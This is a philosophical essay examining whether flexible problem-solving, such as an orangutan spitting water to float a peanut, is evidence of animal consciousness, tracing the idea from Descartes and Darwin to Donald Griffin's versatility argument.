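# Behavioural adaptability as a criterion for animal consciousness, and the limits of Donald Griffin's version

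## Consciousness, adaptable behaviour and what counts as evidence

Behavioural adaptability is an animal's capacity to adjust what it does to changed or unfamiliar circumstances. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether it is evidence of consciousness, that is, whether an animal that copes with an unfamiliar problem is probably thinking about it consciously. Donald Griffin (1915–2003), a zoologist who first became known for proving that bats use echolocation, made the best-known modern argument for treating it as evidence. From the 1970s he urged biologists to resume studying animal minds, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, he treated flexible and versatile behaviour as the chief evidence for consciousness in animals.

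Dahi, a ten-year-old orangutan at the Madrid Zoo, is the kind of case on which such an argument depends. Sebastián-Enesco, Amezcua-Valmala and colleagues (2021, *Raising the level*) fixed an opaque tube upright to the bars of his sleeping room and dropped a peanut into it while he watched. The tube was 26 centimetres long and had a single small hole near the top, so Dahi could neither see nor reach the peanut. The room held no tools, but there was a water tap about a metre and a half away. Dahi had never taken part in an experiment before. He handled and mouthed the tube some 50 times in that first session, without success. Between eight and nine minutes in, he fetched water from the tap in his mouth and spat it into the tube. Three more mouthfuls over the next quarter of an hour floated the peanut up to the hole. In later sessions he needed about two and a half minutes on average.

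The tube's opacity matters because with a transparent one, an ape might spit by chance, see the peanut rise and spit again, which is ordinary trial-and-error learning. Dahi could not see whether spitting was working until the peanut arrived. In control sessions, with a peanut fixed within easy reach or lying on a table outside the cage, he spat into the tube only twice, so he was not simply in the habit of doing it. Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues suggest that he may have anticipated the solution mentally. They are rightly cautious, since they had results from just two animals, and the other, Ron, made no progress until they gave him a transparent tube with the peanut already afloat. In an earlier study, 24 chimpanzees new to the task all failed the opaque version.

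Even if the generous reading is right and Dahi worked out what to do before he did it, the experiment doesn't show whether he consciously experienced anything, such as picturing the peanut rising or feeling annoyed with the tube. It is not obvious what sort of experiment would show this.

### Experience, access and cognition

The question about Dahi's experience concerns phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like for the creature to be in it. Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, concedes that he cannot define the notion without circularity. He thinks we can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, tasting, being in pain and, on his view, having thoughts, wants and emotions. From here on, "consciousness" on its own means phenomenal consciousness.

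Block contrasts phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He does not treat availability for speech as essential, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. To show how access might occur without experience, philosophers imagine a "zombie", a creature that processes information exactly as a person does, and reasons and acts on it, but feels nothing. Block thinks nobody yet knows enough to judge whether such a creature is possible.

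The opposite case is experience without access. Phillips says in *In defense of a distinction* that one of Block's candidates is iconic memory, the visual trace that lingers for a fraction of a second after a display vanishes. On Block's reading, people sometimes experience parts of the display that they cannot use or report, though other researchers dispute this. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, want to recast the whole distinction. On Phillips's account, their proposal would require every conscious state to meet both an access condition and a phenomenal one. Phillips objects that a definition cannot settle whether experience ever occurs without access. The conceptual difference is enough to cause difficulty for the study of animals, since an observer can watch an animal use information but cannot watch it have an experience.

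Cognition is a broader term than either, covering any information processing that guides behaviour, conscious or not. Block describes an experiment in which people count the vowels in a string of words and afterwards can neither recall nor recognise the words. If "reason" was in the string, they are still more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason" than if it was not. They registered the word, and it influenced their later choice without their being aware of remembering it.

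"Sentience" is a more ambiguous term. Some authors use it for phenomenal consciousness in general, while others, particularly in debates about animal welfare law, use it for the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences such as pain. In the narrower sense, consciousness without sentience is at least conceivable, since a creature might consciously see colours and hear sounds without anything ever feeling good or bad to it.

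If Dahi combined what he knew about water with what he knew about the peanut, that looks a lot like access consciousness. Access may be evidence of experience, though it doesn't establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the two to fever and influenza. A patient can have either without the other, but a fever is still a reason to suspect influenza. How strongly access supports experience depends on how the two are connected, and researchers disagree about that.

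### Complex, learned, flexible and new

Writers on clever animals often confuse four descriptions of what the animal did, one of which is that the behaviour was complex. Archerfish, like Dahi, get food by spitting water, in their case at their prey. The behaviour is complex because spotting the target, aiming and hitting it are intricate steps that have to fit together, but most of it seems to be inborn. Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, note that archerfish can adjust details such as timing and direction, but that nobody has reported one using its spit in a completely different context. Complexity alone is weak evidence of awareness, because a very complex behaviour can be almost entirely fixed.

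Learned behaviour comes from the individual's own experience. In the late 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" and recorded how they learned to get out by trial and error. Behaviour learned this way can be quite rigid. A cat that has found an action that opens the box may repeat it in much the same way for as long as it works.

Flexible behaviour changes when circumstances do. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, tested a seven-year-old male who had discovered that he could stand on a large plastic cube to reach food overhead. When they put the cube in various places, he fetched it, and he also used it to reach other things. *Behavioral flexibility*, a review, found no consistent meaning for the term across the 1,867 publications that had used it up to the end of 2018. *Food quality influences behavioural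 flexibility and cognition in wild house mice* defines it as the adjustment of behaviour to changing circumstances, and adds that this need not involve demanding cognition.

A novel challenge is a problem for which neither the animal's evolutionary history nor its own experience has prepared a response. The elephant's first use of the cube may qualify, since Foerder and colleagues saw no trial and error beforehand, and so may Dahi's first success. Neither case is certain, because the standard is strict and an animal's past is seldom fully recorded. Hanus and colleagues think it very likely that the orangutans in an earlier version of the peanut task had spat liquids at things before, and allow that the animals might have seen peanuts floating. But those orangutans had never faced a peanut at the bottom of a tube.

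The same act can also need a different description once an animal has learned it. When Dahi spat his first mouthfuls into the tube, he was, as far as anyone can tell, responding to something new. By the next session, he had learned to spit into that tube.

### Other minds, with and without words

Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so everyone has to judge other minds by outward signs. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. It rarely troubles people in their dealings with each other, because they talk about their experiences constantly and in detail, and their faces and actions mostly fit what they say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best explanation of this pattern is that nearly all of them have experiences broadly like one's own. Doubts about whether a bee or an octopus has experiences are more serious and reasonable.

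Speech provides evidence of consciousness that other behaviour cannot easily provide. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have a blind region in their field of view. When an experimenter flashes a line there, they say they saw nothing, but some can reliably guess whether it was vertical or horizontal. Researchers call this blindsight, and they know that it differs from ordinary sight largely because patients report seeing nothing. Someone who had only the record of correct choices might well attribute them to ordinary, if rather poor, vision.

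The neuroscientist LeDoux (2025) argues in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* that people can respond with or without words to something they are conscious of, but only without words to something they are not conscious of. All of an animal's responses are wordless, so the responses themselves don't show which of them are conscious. His example is a rat that freezes in the face of danger. LeDoux holds that the circuits that control freezing are different from those that produce the feeling of fear, although observers naturally suppose that fear makes the rat freeze. The freezing therefore doesn't prove that the rat feels anything, though it may well feel something.

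LeDoux's objection concerns how to verify consciousness in other animals; he does not make language a condition of being conscious. Because healthy humans all have the same basic kind of brain, a conscious person can assume with some confidence that other people are conscious too. This inference weakens as evolutionary distance grows. He concludes that claims about animal consciousness rest more on intuition and belief than on data.

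That may be too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the privacy of experience puts the question of which animals are conscious out of reach only on a further assumption, that consciousness explains no behaviour except speech. If it does explain some of what animals do, researchers can in principle infer it from what they do. Allen-Hermanson, in *Animal Consciousness*, reviews the ways philosophers have tried to get there:

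- By analogy. An animal resembles people in behaviour, brain and ancestry, so it probably resembles them in experience as well. The trouble is knowing which resemblances count, and anyone who knew that would have no problem of other minds left to solve.
- By inference to the best explanation. Here experience has the status that genes once had, something nobody has seen directly but which accounts for what people do see. This can reach animals very unlike humans. It also requires some idea of what consciousness does, and a sceptic can reply that the same processing without the feeling would explain the behaviour equally well.
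- By direct perception. On this view people infer nothing, and simply see the pain in a wince. It is a more comfortable view to hold about dogs than about fish or insects.

Many current researchers combine the first two. In a passage of *Evaluating animal consciousness* quoted by York University, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) reason that when people and animals behave alike, and the best explanation of the human behaviour involves conscious experience, the animal's behaviour could also count as evidence of experience. To apply this reasoning to the peanut task, researchers would need to know whether conscious experience helps explain how people solve it. Hanus and colleagues gave a version of the task to children, and 58 per cent of the eight-year-olds solved it, against 8 per cent of the four-year-olds. A researcher can ask an eight-year-old whether she pictured the peanut rising before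 she fetched the water, but can rely only on the similarity in behaviour when judging whether Dahi did.

### Markers and the likelihood ratio

Gold is the usual example for explaining how much such a resemblance counts as evidence. Being a metal is a necessary condition for being gold, since nothing that isn't a metal is gold. Consisting of atoms with 79 protons is a sufficient condition, since anything made of such atoms is gold. Shininess is neither necessary nor sufficient, but a shiny yellow pebble is more likely to be gold than a dull grey one, and people found gold by such signs long before anyone knew about protons. A feature that makes something more probable without proving it is called a marker.

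Solving new problems is not necessary for consciousness. Someone lying awake with toothache feels pain without solving anything. Ron's failure with the opaque tube is therefore poor evidence that he has no experiences. Nor can anyone currently show that solving new problems is sufficient, because the same outward act can have different internal causes. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* gives the example of a blink, which is normally automatic, and a wink, which is deliberate. An onlooker may be unable to tell them apart. On present knowledge, then, success with a new problem could be at most a marker of consciousness.

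Markers differ in strength, and the measure of strength is the likelihood ratio. Take the probability of seeing the behaviour if the animal is conscious, and divide it by the probability of seeing the behaviour if the animal is not:

likelihood ratio = P(behaviour, if conscious) ÷ P(behaviour, if not conscious)

The likelihood ratio shows how far the evidence should move someone's opinion. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio (Koch, 2026, *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*).

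Suppose that 60 out of every 100 conscious animals would solve a certain problem, and that 20 out of every 100 non-conscious animals would solve it too. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so seeing an animal succeed should triple the odds that it is conscious. Two people can respond correctly to this evidence and still disagree, because they may start from different probabilities. Someone who began at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent.

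The same calculation applies to failure. Of the conscious animals, 40 in 100 would fail, and of the others, 80 in 100, so the ratio is one half and the person who began at 50 per cent drops to about 33. That is a fall of about 17 points, compared with the 25-point rise after success. The asymmetry depends on the numbers chosen, but it fits a suggestion in *Everything and nothing is conscious* that finding a marker may raise confidence more than missing one lowers it. If non-conscious animals would also succeed 60 times in 100, the ratio is 1 and success should not change anyone's confidence, however remarkable it is.

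A doctor can check a blood test's accuracy on patients whose condition other examinations have established. *All animals are conscious in their own way* summarises a proposal by the philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues to rate tests for consciousness in a similar way, by how many conscious subjects they correctly identify and how often they give a false positive. For animals, though, there is no agreed list of conscious and non-conscious species to try the tests on, so nobody has the real figures. The probabilities that go into the ratio are, as Koch says of such figures, degrees of belief.

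Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an animal without consciousness would behave the same way. It is easy to believe that a conscious orangutan would occasionally come up with the idea of floating a peanut, but harder to say how often an orangutan that felt nothing would do so. Much of the dispute over Griffin's argument is about this second probability.

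## Adaptability as a mark of mind before Griffin

Long before Griffin, Descartes asked what a creature could do without a mind. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he imagined machines built to look like animals and humans. He thought nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from a real ape. A machine in human shape would be easier to detect, and he proposed two ways to test for one.

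### Descartes's two tests

Descartes' first test is conversation. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, even one that cried out that it was hurt when somebody touched it in a certain place. But he could not imagine one that varied its words to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can.

Descartes's second test is general competence in action. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. He argues that reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation, whereas a mechanism needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, for any machine to contain enough different parts to cope with everything that happens in life.

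Descartes thought that animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. Many animals surpass people at particular tasks, such as building a honeycomb, Hatfield's example in *Animals*, but show no skill at all in others. Descartes took this unevenness as evidence against their having reason, since a clock also keeps time better than people do.

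Descartes would not have been much impressed by Dahi's success with the peanut, and would have wanted to know what else Dahi could do. That is a fair demand, but his evidence doesn't support his conclusion that animals have no reason at all. Their failures would equally fit their having less of it than people. His choice between a universal instrument and a collection of special-purpose parts leaves no room for an animal that might cope with a moderate range of unfamiliar situations. He also had a religious reason for wanting a sharp line between people and animals. He feared that people who believed animals had souls like theirs would expect nothing after death, any "more than flies and ants".

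Both tests are for thought, and scholars disagree about whether Descartes also denied that animals feel anything. Cottingham (1978) argues in *A Brute to the Brutes?* that he did not. In a letter of 1649, Descartes wrote that he denied animals thought but not sensation, so far as sensation depends on a bodily organ. In an earlier letter, he described a magpie that had learned to say good-day to its mistress for treats, and he said the word expressed the bird's hope of eating.

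Hatfield holds the more traditional view and cites a letter of 1640 in which Descartes says that animals make the outward movements that accompany pain in people, but do not have pain "in the strict sense". On this reading, Descartes thought that a creature without understanding could not feel. Cottingham admits that Descartes's metaphysics creates a difficulty for the kinder interpretation. If the world contains only thinking minds and extended matter, it has no obvious place for the hunger of an animal that has no mind.

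If Cottingham is right, an animal could fail both of Descartes' tests and still be in pain. On Hatfield's view, an animal that failed them could not be in pain, but this conclusion depends on a theory that ties feeling to understanding. Anyone who rejects that theory can accept everything Descartes observed about parrots and still think that parrots feel.

### Darwin's earthworms

Nearly two and a half centuries later, in *The Formation of Vegetable Mould* (1881), Charles Darwin looked for intelligence in earthworms, which plug the mouths of their burrows with leaves and other objects. A person plugging a small round hole with leaves would use intelligence, and would usually pull them in by the pointed end. Darwin wanted to know what guided the worms. If it was a fixed instinct, they would draw in every kind of leaf in the same way. If it was chance, they would seize the tip, base or middle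 indifferently. They might also try one method after another until something worked. If none of these explanations fitted, he thought, only intelligence was left.

Darwin began by pulling 227 withered leaves out of burrows. The worms had drawn in 80 per cent by the tip, 9 per cent by the base and 11 per cent by the middle, which made chance an unlikely explanation. But many fallen rhododendron leaves are narrower towards the stalk, and of 91 that worms had drawn in, 66 per cent had gone in by the base. Rhododendrons are foreign to England, and Darwin found it incredible that worms could have inherited an instinct for handling leaves that their ancestors had never met.

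Next he cut long triangles out of writing paper, rubbed them with fat to protect them from the damp, and scattered them near burrows. Worms drew in 303 of them, 62 per cent by the apex and 23 per cent by the base. If they had gripped the triangles at random, they should have drawn in more by the base, because the third nearest the base has five times the area of the third nearest the apex.

To check whether the worms had first tried the base and given up, Darwin examined 89 triangles that they had pulled in apex first. He had found that dragging a triangle in by its base left creases that would not come out even in water, but only 7 of the 89 had creased bases. He inferred, "improbable as is the inference", that worms can somehow judge which end is better to pull.

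Another of Darwin's experiments shows how easily this kind of reasoning can go wrong. The pine leaves in his garden consisted of two needles joined at the base, and worms almost always drew them in by the base, the only end that worked well, as if they understood the leaf's shape. Darwin glued the tips of the needles together so that either end would work, and the worms still drew in 108 of 121 leaves by the base. He concluded that something about the base must attract them.

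A similar explanation might cover the triangles. A worm with an inborn tendency to pull on the narrower end of whatever it touches would handle most of the paper correctly without any notion of its shape. Ruling out a special instinct for each kind of leaf does not rule out a general tendency like this one. The problem was also not entirely new, since the worms' ancestors had never met writing paper but had presumably been plugging holes with thin, flat things for a very long time. Even if Darwin was right about the worms' intelligence, his argument leaves open whether they experienced anything as they worked.

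### Learning as the criterion

Darwin's protégé George Romanes took consciousness and choice to be the distinctive marks of mind in *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, an extract from his book *Animal Intelligence* (1882). He recognised that some movements look deliberate but are not. If a man's broken back has severed the connection between his brain and his legs, his feet still draw away when somebody pinches them, though he feels nothing. Behaviour that suits the circumstances is therefore not enough to show that a mind is present.

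Romanes proposed a stricter criterion, that the animal learn from its own experience to make new adjustments or modify old ones. He thought of a reflex as inherited machinery that always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. He reasoned that heredity could not have provided in advance for changes to that machinery during one animal's life, so an animal that learned must be doing more than reflex action.

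Darwin knew of this criterion and applied it to the story of a cobra that had put its head into a hole and swallowed a toad. The snake could not get its head out with the toad inside it, so it disgorged the toad. It swallowed the toad again and had to disgorge it again, then seized it by one leg and pulled it out. The snake seemed to have profited by experience, although Darwin said the evidence would have been much plainer if it had also seized a toad by the leg on a later occasion.

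The worms do less well by the same standard. Darwin showed that they did not usually try the wrong end first, so their behaviour did not provide the evidence of learning that Romanes required. A criterion based on learning from mistakes may miss the ability to get something right at the first attempt, and vice versa. Dahi's first success with the opaque tube would not have satisfied Romanes by itself, but the quicker solutions in later sessions would have.

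The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan used much the same criterion in *Animal Behaviour* (1900) to exclude plants. In one of his examples, an impulse runs rapidly along a plant's sensitive horns and a membrane suddenly ruptures. Morgan admired the adaptation, but he saw no hint that any plant profited from individual experience, and so no sign of conscious guidance.

According to the psychologist Robert Yerkes, in *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (1905), the physiologist Jacques Loeb treated the ability to learn from experience as the criterion of associative memory, and associative memory as the criterion of consciousness. Associative memory is the capacity to connect things that have occurred together, so that one later calls up the other. Yerkes contrasted Loeb with Hugo Münsterberg, who held that the only criterion was "acknowledgment", meaning that the conscious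 animals are the ones people treat as conscious. Loeb's criterion is far more useful to an experimenter, who can at least test whether an animal learns.

But Loeb's second step needs its own argument. An animal that learns has retained something from its past, but it may have done so without awareness, like the people who counted vowels in Block's example. Romanes has the same problem, because he ruled out only machinery that stays the same, and an animal could inherit a mechanism that changes with experience. More recent researchers who use learning as a marker of consciousness have therefore looked for particular kinds of learning.

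### Morgan's inference and his canon

Morgan also tried to explain how we infer minds from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his method as a double induction. A psychologist first notes what goes on in his own mind when he behaves in certain ways. He then infers that similar behaviour in other people has similar mental causes, and finally extends the inference to animals. Morgan thought this method encouraged people to find human thoughts in animals, so he added a rule to curb this.

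The rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will explain it. For example, a visitor who saw Morgan's terrier Tony open the garden gate might have supposed that the dog understood how it worked. But Morgan had watched Tony learn to do it gradually, through many unsuccessful attempts. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan argued that associations formed through the senses could explain all but a very small part of what animals do.

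The canon forbids crediting Tony with an understanding of the gate when trial and error would account for his success, but it doesn't forbid saying that he was conscious. He may have wanted to get out, and been pleased when the gate opened, without understanding the latch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Floy Washburn, whose textbook *The Animal Mind* appeared in 1908, read the canon this way, as a warning against attributing complex conscious states where simpler ones would do. She thought nobody could prove that even the simplest living things lacked consciousness, and she discussed what an amoeba's experiences might be like, if it had any. Many later commentators took the canon to discourage talk of animal consciousness in general.

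A simpler explanation does not show that the higher faculty is missing. If dogs that cannot reason would learn to open the gate just as often as dogs that can, Tony's success is not evidence for or against reasoning. Morgan later clarified that he did not object to a more complex interpretation when there was independent evidence that the species had higher faculties. His canon also depends on ranking faculties from lower to higher, and psychologists may disagree about the ranking. Consciousness has no obvious place in that ranking, because simple associations and elaborate reasoning might both occur with or without experience.

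### Huxley's frog and James's reply

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had meanwhile raised a more basic difficulty. In 1874 he described experiments on a frog that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed very similar reflexes even after he had severed its spinal cord or removed large parts of its brain. Huxley argued that a frog without a brain could not be conscious. Since it could still do the same sort of things as before, he concluded that consciousness was unnecessary for behaviour. He applied this to people as well as animals, writing that there was no proof that any conscious state ever caused a movement of the body. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. It holds that the brain produces both behaviour and experience, and that experience has no effects of its own.

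If Huxley was right, consciousness does not explain what an animal does, so nobody can infer that an animal is conscious on the grounds that consciousness explains its behaviour. Behaviour might still be a marker of consciousness, as a flash of lightning is a sign that thunder will follow, though the flash does not cause the thunder. But an observer would need some other reason to believe that the behaviour and the experience go together in animals as they do in people.

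Huxley's conclusion goes further than the frog supports. He assumed that an animal without a brain has no experience, which is plausible but not something he could observe. And even if the frog's reflexes needed no consciousness, other behaviour might. Romanes concluded only that some well-adapted movements occur without consciousness, based on the similar case of the man with the broken back. He then looked for a different kind of behaviour that would indicate a mind.

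William James replied to epiphenomenalism in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by pointing out that pleasures and pains mostly match an animal's biological needs. Burning is harmful and hurts, whereas breathing, which is necessary, does not cause agony. If feelings had no effects, it would make no difference to an animal's survival which feeling went with which event, and burning might just as well be delightful. James thought natural selection best explained the match, and selection can favour a feeling only if the feeling has effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that his argument still stands up well.

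An epiphenomenalist can answer that whatever brain process makes an animal pull away from a fire also hurts by its nature. James anticipated this answer and objected that it requires feelings and needs to have been in harmony from the start. His explanation is better if feelings could have been matched with events differently, but that is hard to establish.

Even if James was right, his argument gives only limited support to adaptable behaviour as a mark of consciousness. The argument makes it reasonable to think that pain helps keep animals away from fires, but it does not show that conscious thought helps them solve unfamiliar problems, since an animal could be conscious of pain and still solve problems unconsciously.

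### Behaviourism and early ethology

American psychologists found a way to study animals without settling any of this. Thorndike's puzzle boxes let them measure learning by recording how an animal's escapes improved. His "law of effect", the principle that animals tend to repeat actions that have good results, still referred to feelings, in the form of the animal's "satisfaction or discomfort". But John B. Watson, from 1913, and later B. F. Skinner refused to explain behaviour by mental states that nobody could observe. Under the influence of their approach, known as behaviourism, American psychology became largely a science of behaviour alone.

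The behaviourists kept some of the old vocabulary. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, recalls that they used the name "fear conditioning" for a standard procedure in which an animal learns that a harmless signal precedes something unpleasant and begins to react defensively to the signal. By "fear" they meant the relation between the danger and the defensive behaviour, not a feeling. A behaviourist could therefore study in great detail how animals adjust to changed conditions, as many did, without treating the adjustment as evidence of experience.

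Edward Tolman was among the dissenters. He noticed that rats in mazes sometimes paused where they had to choose a path, as if they were trying out the alternatives in their heads. He called this "vicarious trial and error" and argued that behaviour was purposive and cognitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that modern recordings from rats' brains support the idea that rats simulate different courses of action. The recordings are good evidence of cognition, though not in themselves of experience.

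In Europe, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, which combined fieldwork with experiments on captive animals. They thought the American psychologists paid too little attention to how animals live, but they were no keener to discuss consciousness. In a passage that LeDoux quotes, Tinbergen argued that people know hunger, anger and fear only by introspection, so applying these words to another species was "merely a guess" about its subjective state. Jakob von Uexküll took the minority view, insisting that biologists should treat an animal as a subject with its own world of perception and action.

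Behaviourists and ethologists had decided that they could study behaviour without asking whether animals have experiences, and for several decades most of them did. They had not discovered that animals lack experiences. When Griffin revived the question in the 1970s, he first had to persuade biologists that evidence could bear on it at all, and then that versatile behaviour was the right evidence. Many of them criticised him heavily for trying.

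## Griffin's argument from versatile behaviour

Before Griffin turned to animal minds, experts had more than once told him during his career that animals could not do things they turned out to do. As a student in the late 1930s, he wondered whether birds might steer by the sun or the stars on long flights. His elders answered that birds would need a sort of almanac to correct for the sun's movement across the sky. In the 1950s, other researchers showed that birds do make that correction, at least roughly. In *The Question of Animal Awareness*, Griffin (1981) blamed a "simplicity filter" that had kept him and his colleagues from considering more complicated possibilities.

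Griffin had also underestimated bats. He and Robert Galambos discovered that bats avoid obstacles by listening to the echoes of their own ultrasonic cries. But for years he did not seriously consider that they might also hunt this way, because authorities thought a tiny insect would return too faint an echo. Even after he had watched bats hunting in the wild, they might still have been finding insects by the sound of the insects' wings. Griffin and two colleagues therefore let bats hunt fruit flies in a dark room filled with noise loud enough to drown out the wingbeats, and weighed the bats before and after. The bats gained weight about as fast as they did in the quiet with the lights on. When the experimenters used fairly weak ultrasonic noise instead, the bats stopped hunting.

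These experiences gave Griffin good reason not to dismiss animal consciousness just because it sounded far-fetched. But they were not evidence that animals are conscious, and he acknowledged that some speculations about animals would prove wrong.

### From communication to versatility

In *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976, enlarged in 1981), Griffin called for a new field, cognitive ethology, which would study animal minds in natural settings and in the light of evolution. He expected its best evidence to come from communication. People learn about each other's experiences largely through words and gestures, and he wanted to extend the same method to animals.

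Griffin compared a zoologist studying animal signals to an anthropologist among people whose language no outsider knows. The anthropologist might learn a good deal by watching and listening, but nobody would trust his grasp of the language until he had held a conversation in it. Griffin suggested that zoologists should also try to take part. One might disguise himself as a chimpanzee, including the smell. Another might operate a mechanical bee inside a hive, where honeybees perform a "waggle dance" that indicates the direction and distance of food. The researcher Esch had already moved a crude model over the honeycomb in the pattern of this dance. Bees often followed the model and signalled to it to stop and hand over food, and they attacked it if it didn't stop. Griffin hoped that a better model could carry on a dialogue with them.

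Other kinds of versatile behaviour played a smaller part in the 1981 book. Griffin listed toolmaking, cooperative hunting and "inventive solutions of newly arisen problems" among the signs of conscious intention, but he suggested that communication had a special status. Communicating animals attend to each other, and what one signals depends on what the other has just signalled. Griffin said this was an intuitively appealing hypothesis and not a rigorous argument.

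Griffin gave a reason to distrust the kind of argument he would later use. Ecologists had found that most animals are fairly efficient at finding food, choosing mates and rearing young. But the evolutionary reasoning applies to algae as well as to chimpanzees, so he concluded that the effectiveness of animals' tactics does not readily show whether they are aware.

The book nevertheless contains the main elements of the later argument. People learning to drive think about each movement of their feet, whereas practised drivers think about the child in the road and brake without considering how. Griffin inferred that an animal that has just mastered something difficult is somewhat more likely than not to be aware of what it is doing, but that its attention may wander after hundreds of repetitions. He also noted that conscious attention usually improves people's performance of new and challenging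 tasks, and added that "perhaps this principle also applies to other species".

Versatility became more prominent in Griffin's later work, though he never gave up on communication, returning to it in *Animal Thinking* (1984) and *Animal Minds* (1992). Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, quote his claim in the 1992 book that from animals' signals "much can reasonably be inferred about their subjective experiences". The 2001 edition still describes communication as a "window" on what animals think and feel, but it also discusses animals that respond well to situations for which neither their genes nor their experience has prepared them, even when they do not communicate about it. Griffin (2000) had already written in *Scientific Approaches to Animal Consciousness* that such versatility "strongly suggests" simple conscious thinking about alternative actions.

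Griffin gave his most explicit version of the argument in a review written with Gayle Speck, which appeared online in December 2003, a month after his death, and in print in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of versatile behaviour as his chief evidence therefore fits his last writings better than the book that made his case famous. The difference is not sharp, because he was often impressed by the versatility of animal communication. When honeybees swarm, for example, scouts dance to advertise possible nest sites. Griffin and Speck describe a study of 113 scouts that first danced for sites the swarm did not choose, 34 of which switched to dancing for the chosen site.

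### His definition and his three kinds of evidence

Griffin and Speck define consciousness as "the subjective state of feeling or thinking about objects and events". An animal can be conscious in this sense without thinking about itself or its own thoughts. It only needs to experience something, such as seeing a hawk or wanting food. They hypothesise that animals are sometimes conscious in this way, and that animals choose actions they believe will get them what they want or help them avoid what they dislike or fear.

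The word "subjective" indicates that they mean phenomenal consciousness. But an animal that uses its beliefs to choose between actions also has access consciousness, and it is easy to mistake evidence of access consciousness for evidence of experience.

The evidence that they think raises the probability of animal consciousness is of three kinds:

- Shared neural organisation. Central nervous systems work in much the same way in a wide variety of animals, and neuroscientists looking for the brain processes that accompany human consciousness have found none that only humans have.
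- Versatile responses to unpredictable challenges. Griffin and Speck include toolmaking, certain feats of memory, and forms of learning that seem to require awareness in people.
- Communication. This includes the signs and words that people have taught to apes and parrots, experiments in which animals answer by touching a screen, and natural signals such as alarm calls.

The neural evidence has limits. Griffin and Speck admit that nobody has identified a brain process that is certainly both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Such a process, once found, may turn out to exist only in humans.

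Vervet monkeys have distinct alarm calls for three major predators, so a monkey that hears a call learns something about the danger. Griffin and Speck think a zoologist who hears the call may also learn something about what the caller is thinking or feeling. But a critic can agree that a call means "leopard" and still doubt that the caller feels afraid.

### The three premises

The versatility argument takes up a single sentence in the review's abstract. Appropriate responses to novel challenges suggest consciousness, Griffin and Speck write, because "such versatility is most effectively organized by conscious thinking". The argument has three premises:

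1. The novelty premise: the animal has responded appropriately to a novel challenge.
2. The effectiveness premise: conscious thinking is the most effective way to organise such responses.
3. The selection premise: animals that respond in this way probably use the most effective means.

Griffin concludes that the animal is more likely to have been thinking consciously than we would otherwise have thought. Applied to Dahi, the argument would be that nothing in his past had prepared him to float a peanut up a tube, that thinking consciously about water and peanuts is the best way to come up with the idea, and that an orangutan who comes up with it has probably done so in the best way.

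Griffin and Speck state the novelty and effectiveness premises but leave the selection premise implicit, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose flying is the most effective way to get from London to Edinburgh. A woman who has just arrived in Edinburgh may still have come by train. We could conclude that she probably flew only if we knew that travellers usually choose the most effective way. Similarly, even if conscious thinking is the most effective way to solve a new problem, Dahi may have solved it another way.

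Griffin's earlier book suggests how he might have defended the selection premise. He argued there that natural selection would favour mental experiences if they improved animals' behaviour, and he knew of nobody who had suggested a disadvantage to being conscious. But natural selection can only favour a trait that has already appeared in some ancestor, and whether consciousness had appeared in a given animal's ancestors is part of what the argument is meant to help settle. Animals might also manage well enough with an unconscious method, particularly if conscious thinking is slow. Griffin himself warned that someone with enough imagination can nearly always think of an adaptive advantage for a trait.

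The passage meant to support the effectiveness premise also raises a problem for it. Griffin and Speck concede that "Complex cognition can occur in our brains without consciousness", then say that when an unexpected challenge arises, considering alternative actions and choosing the most promising is often more effective than relying on routine responses. This is surely true, but the premise requires a comparison between conscious and unconscious consideration of alternatives. If unconscious cognition can be complex, Griffin and Speck need a reason to think that unconscious consideration of alternatives could not be equally effective.

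### The probability of awareness

Griffin and Speck call the probability that an animal has a particular conscious experience pA, short for "probability of awareness". A pA of 1 means the animal certainly has the experience, and a pA of 0 means it certainly does not. An animal's pA can differ from one experience to another. For example, one might think it very unlikely that a dog is looking forward to next week, but very likely that it feels pain when somebody treads on its paw.

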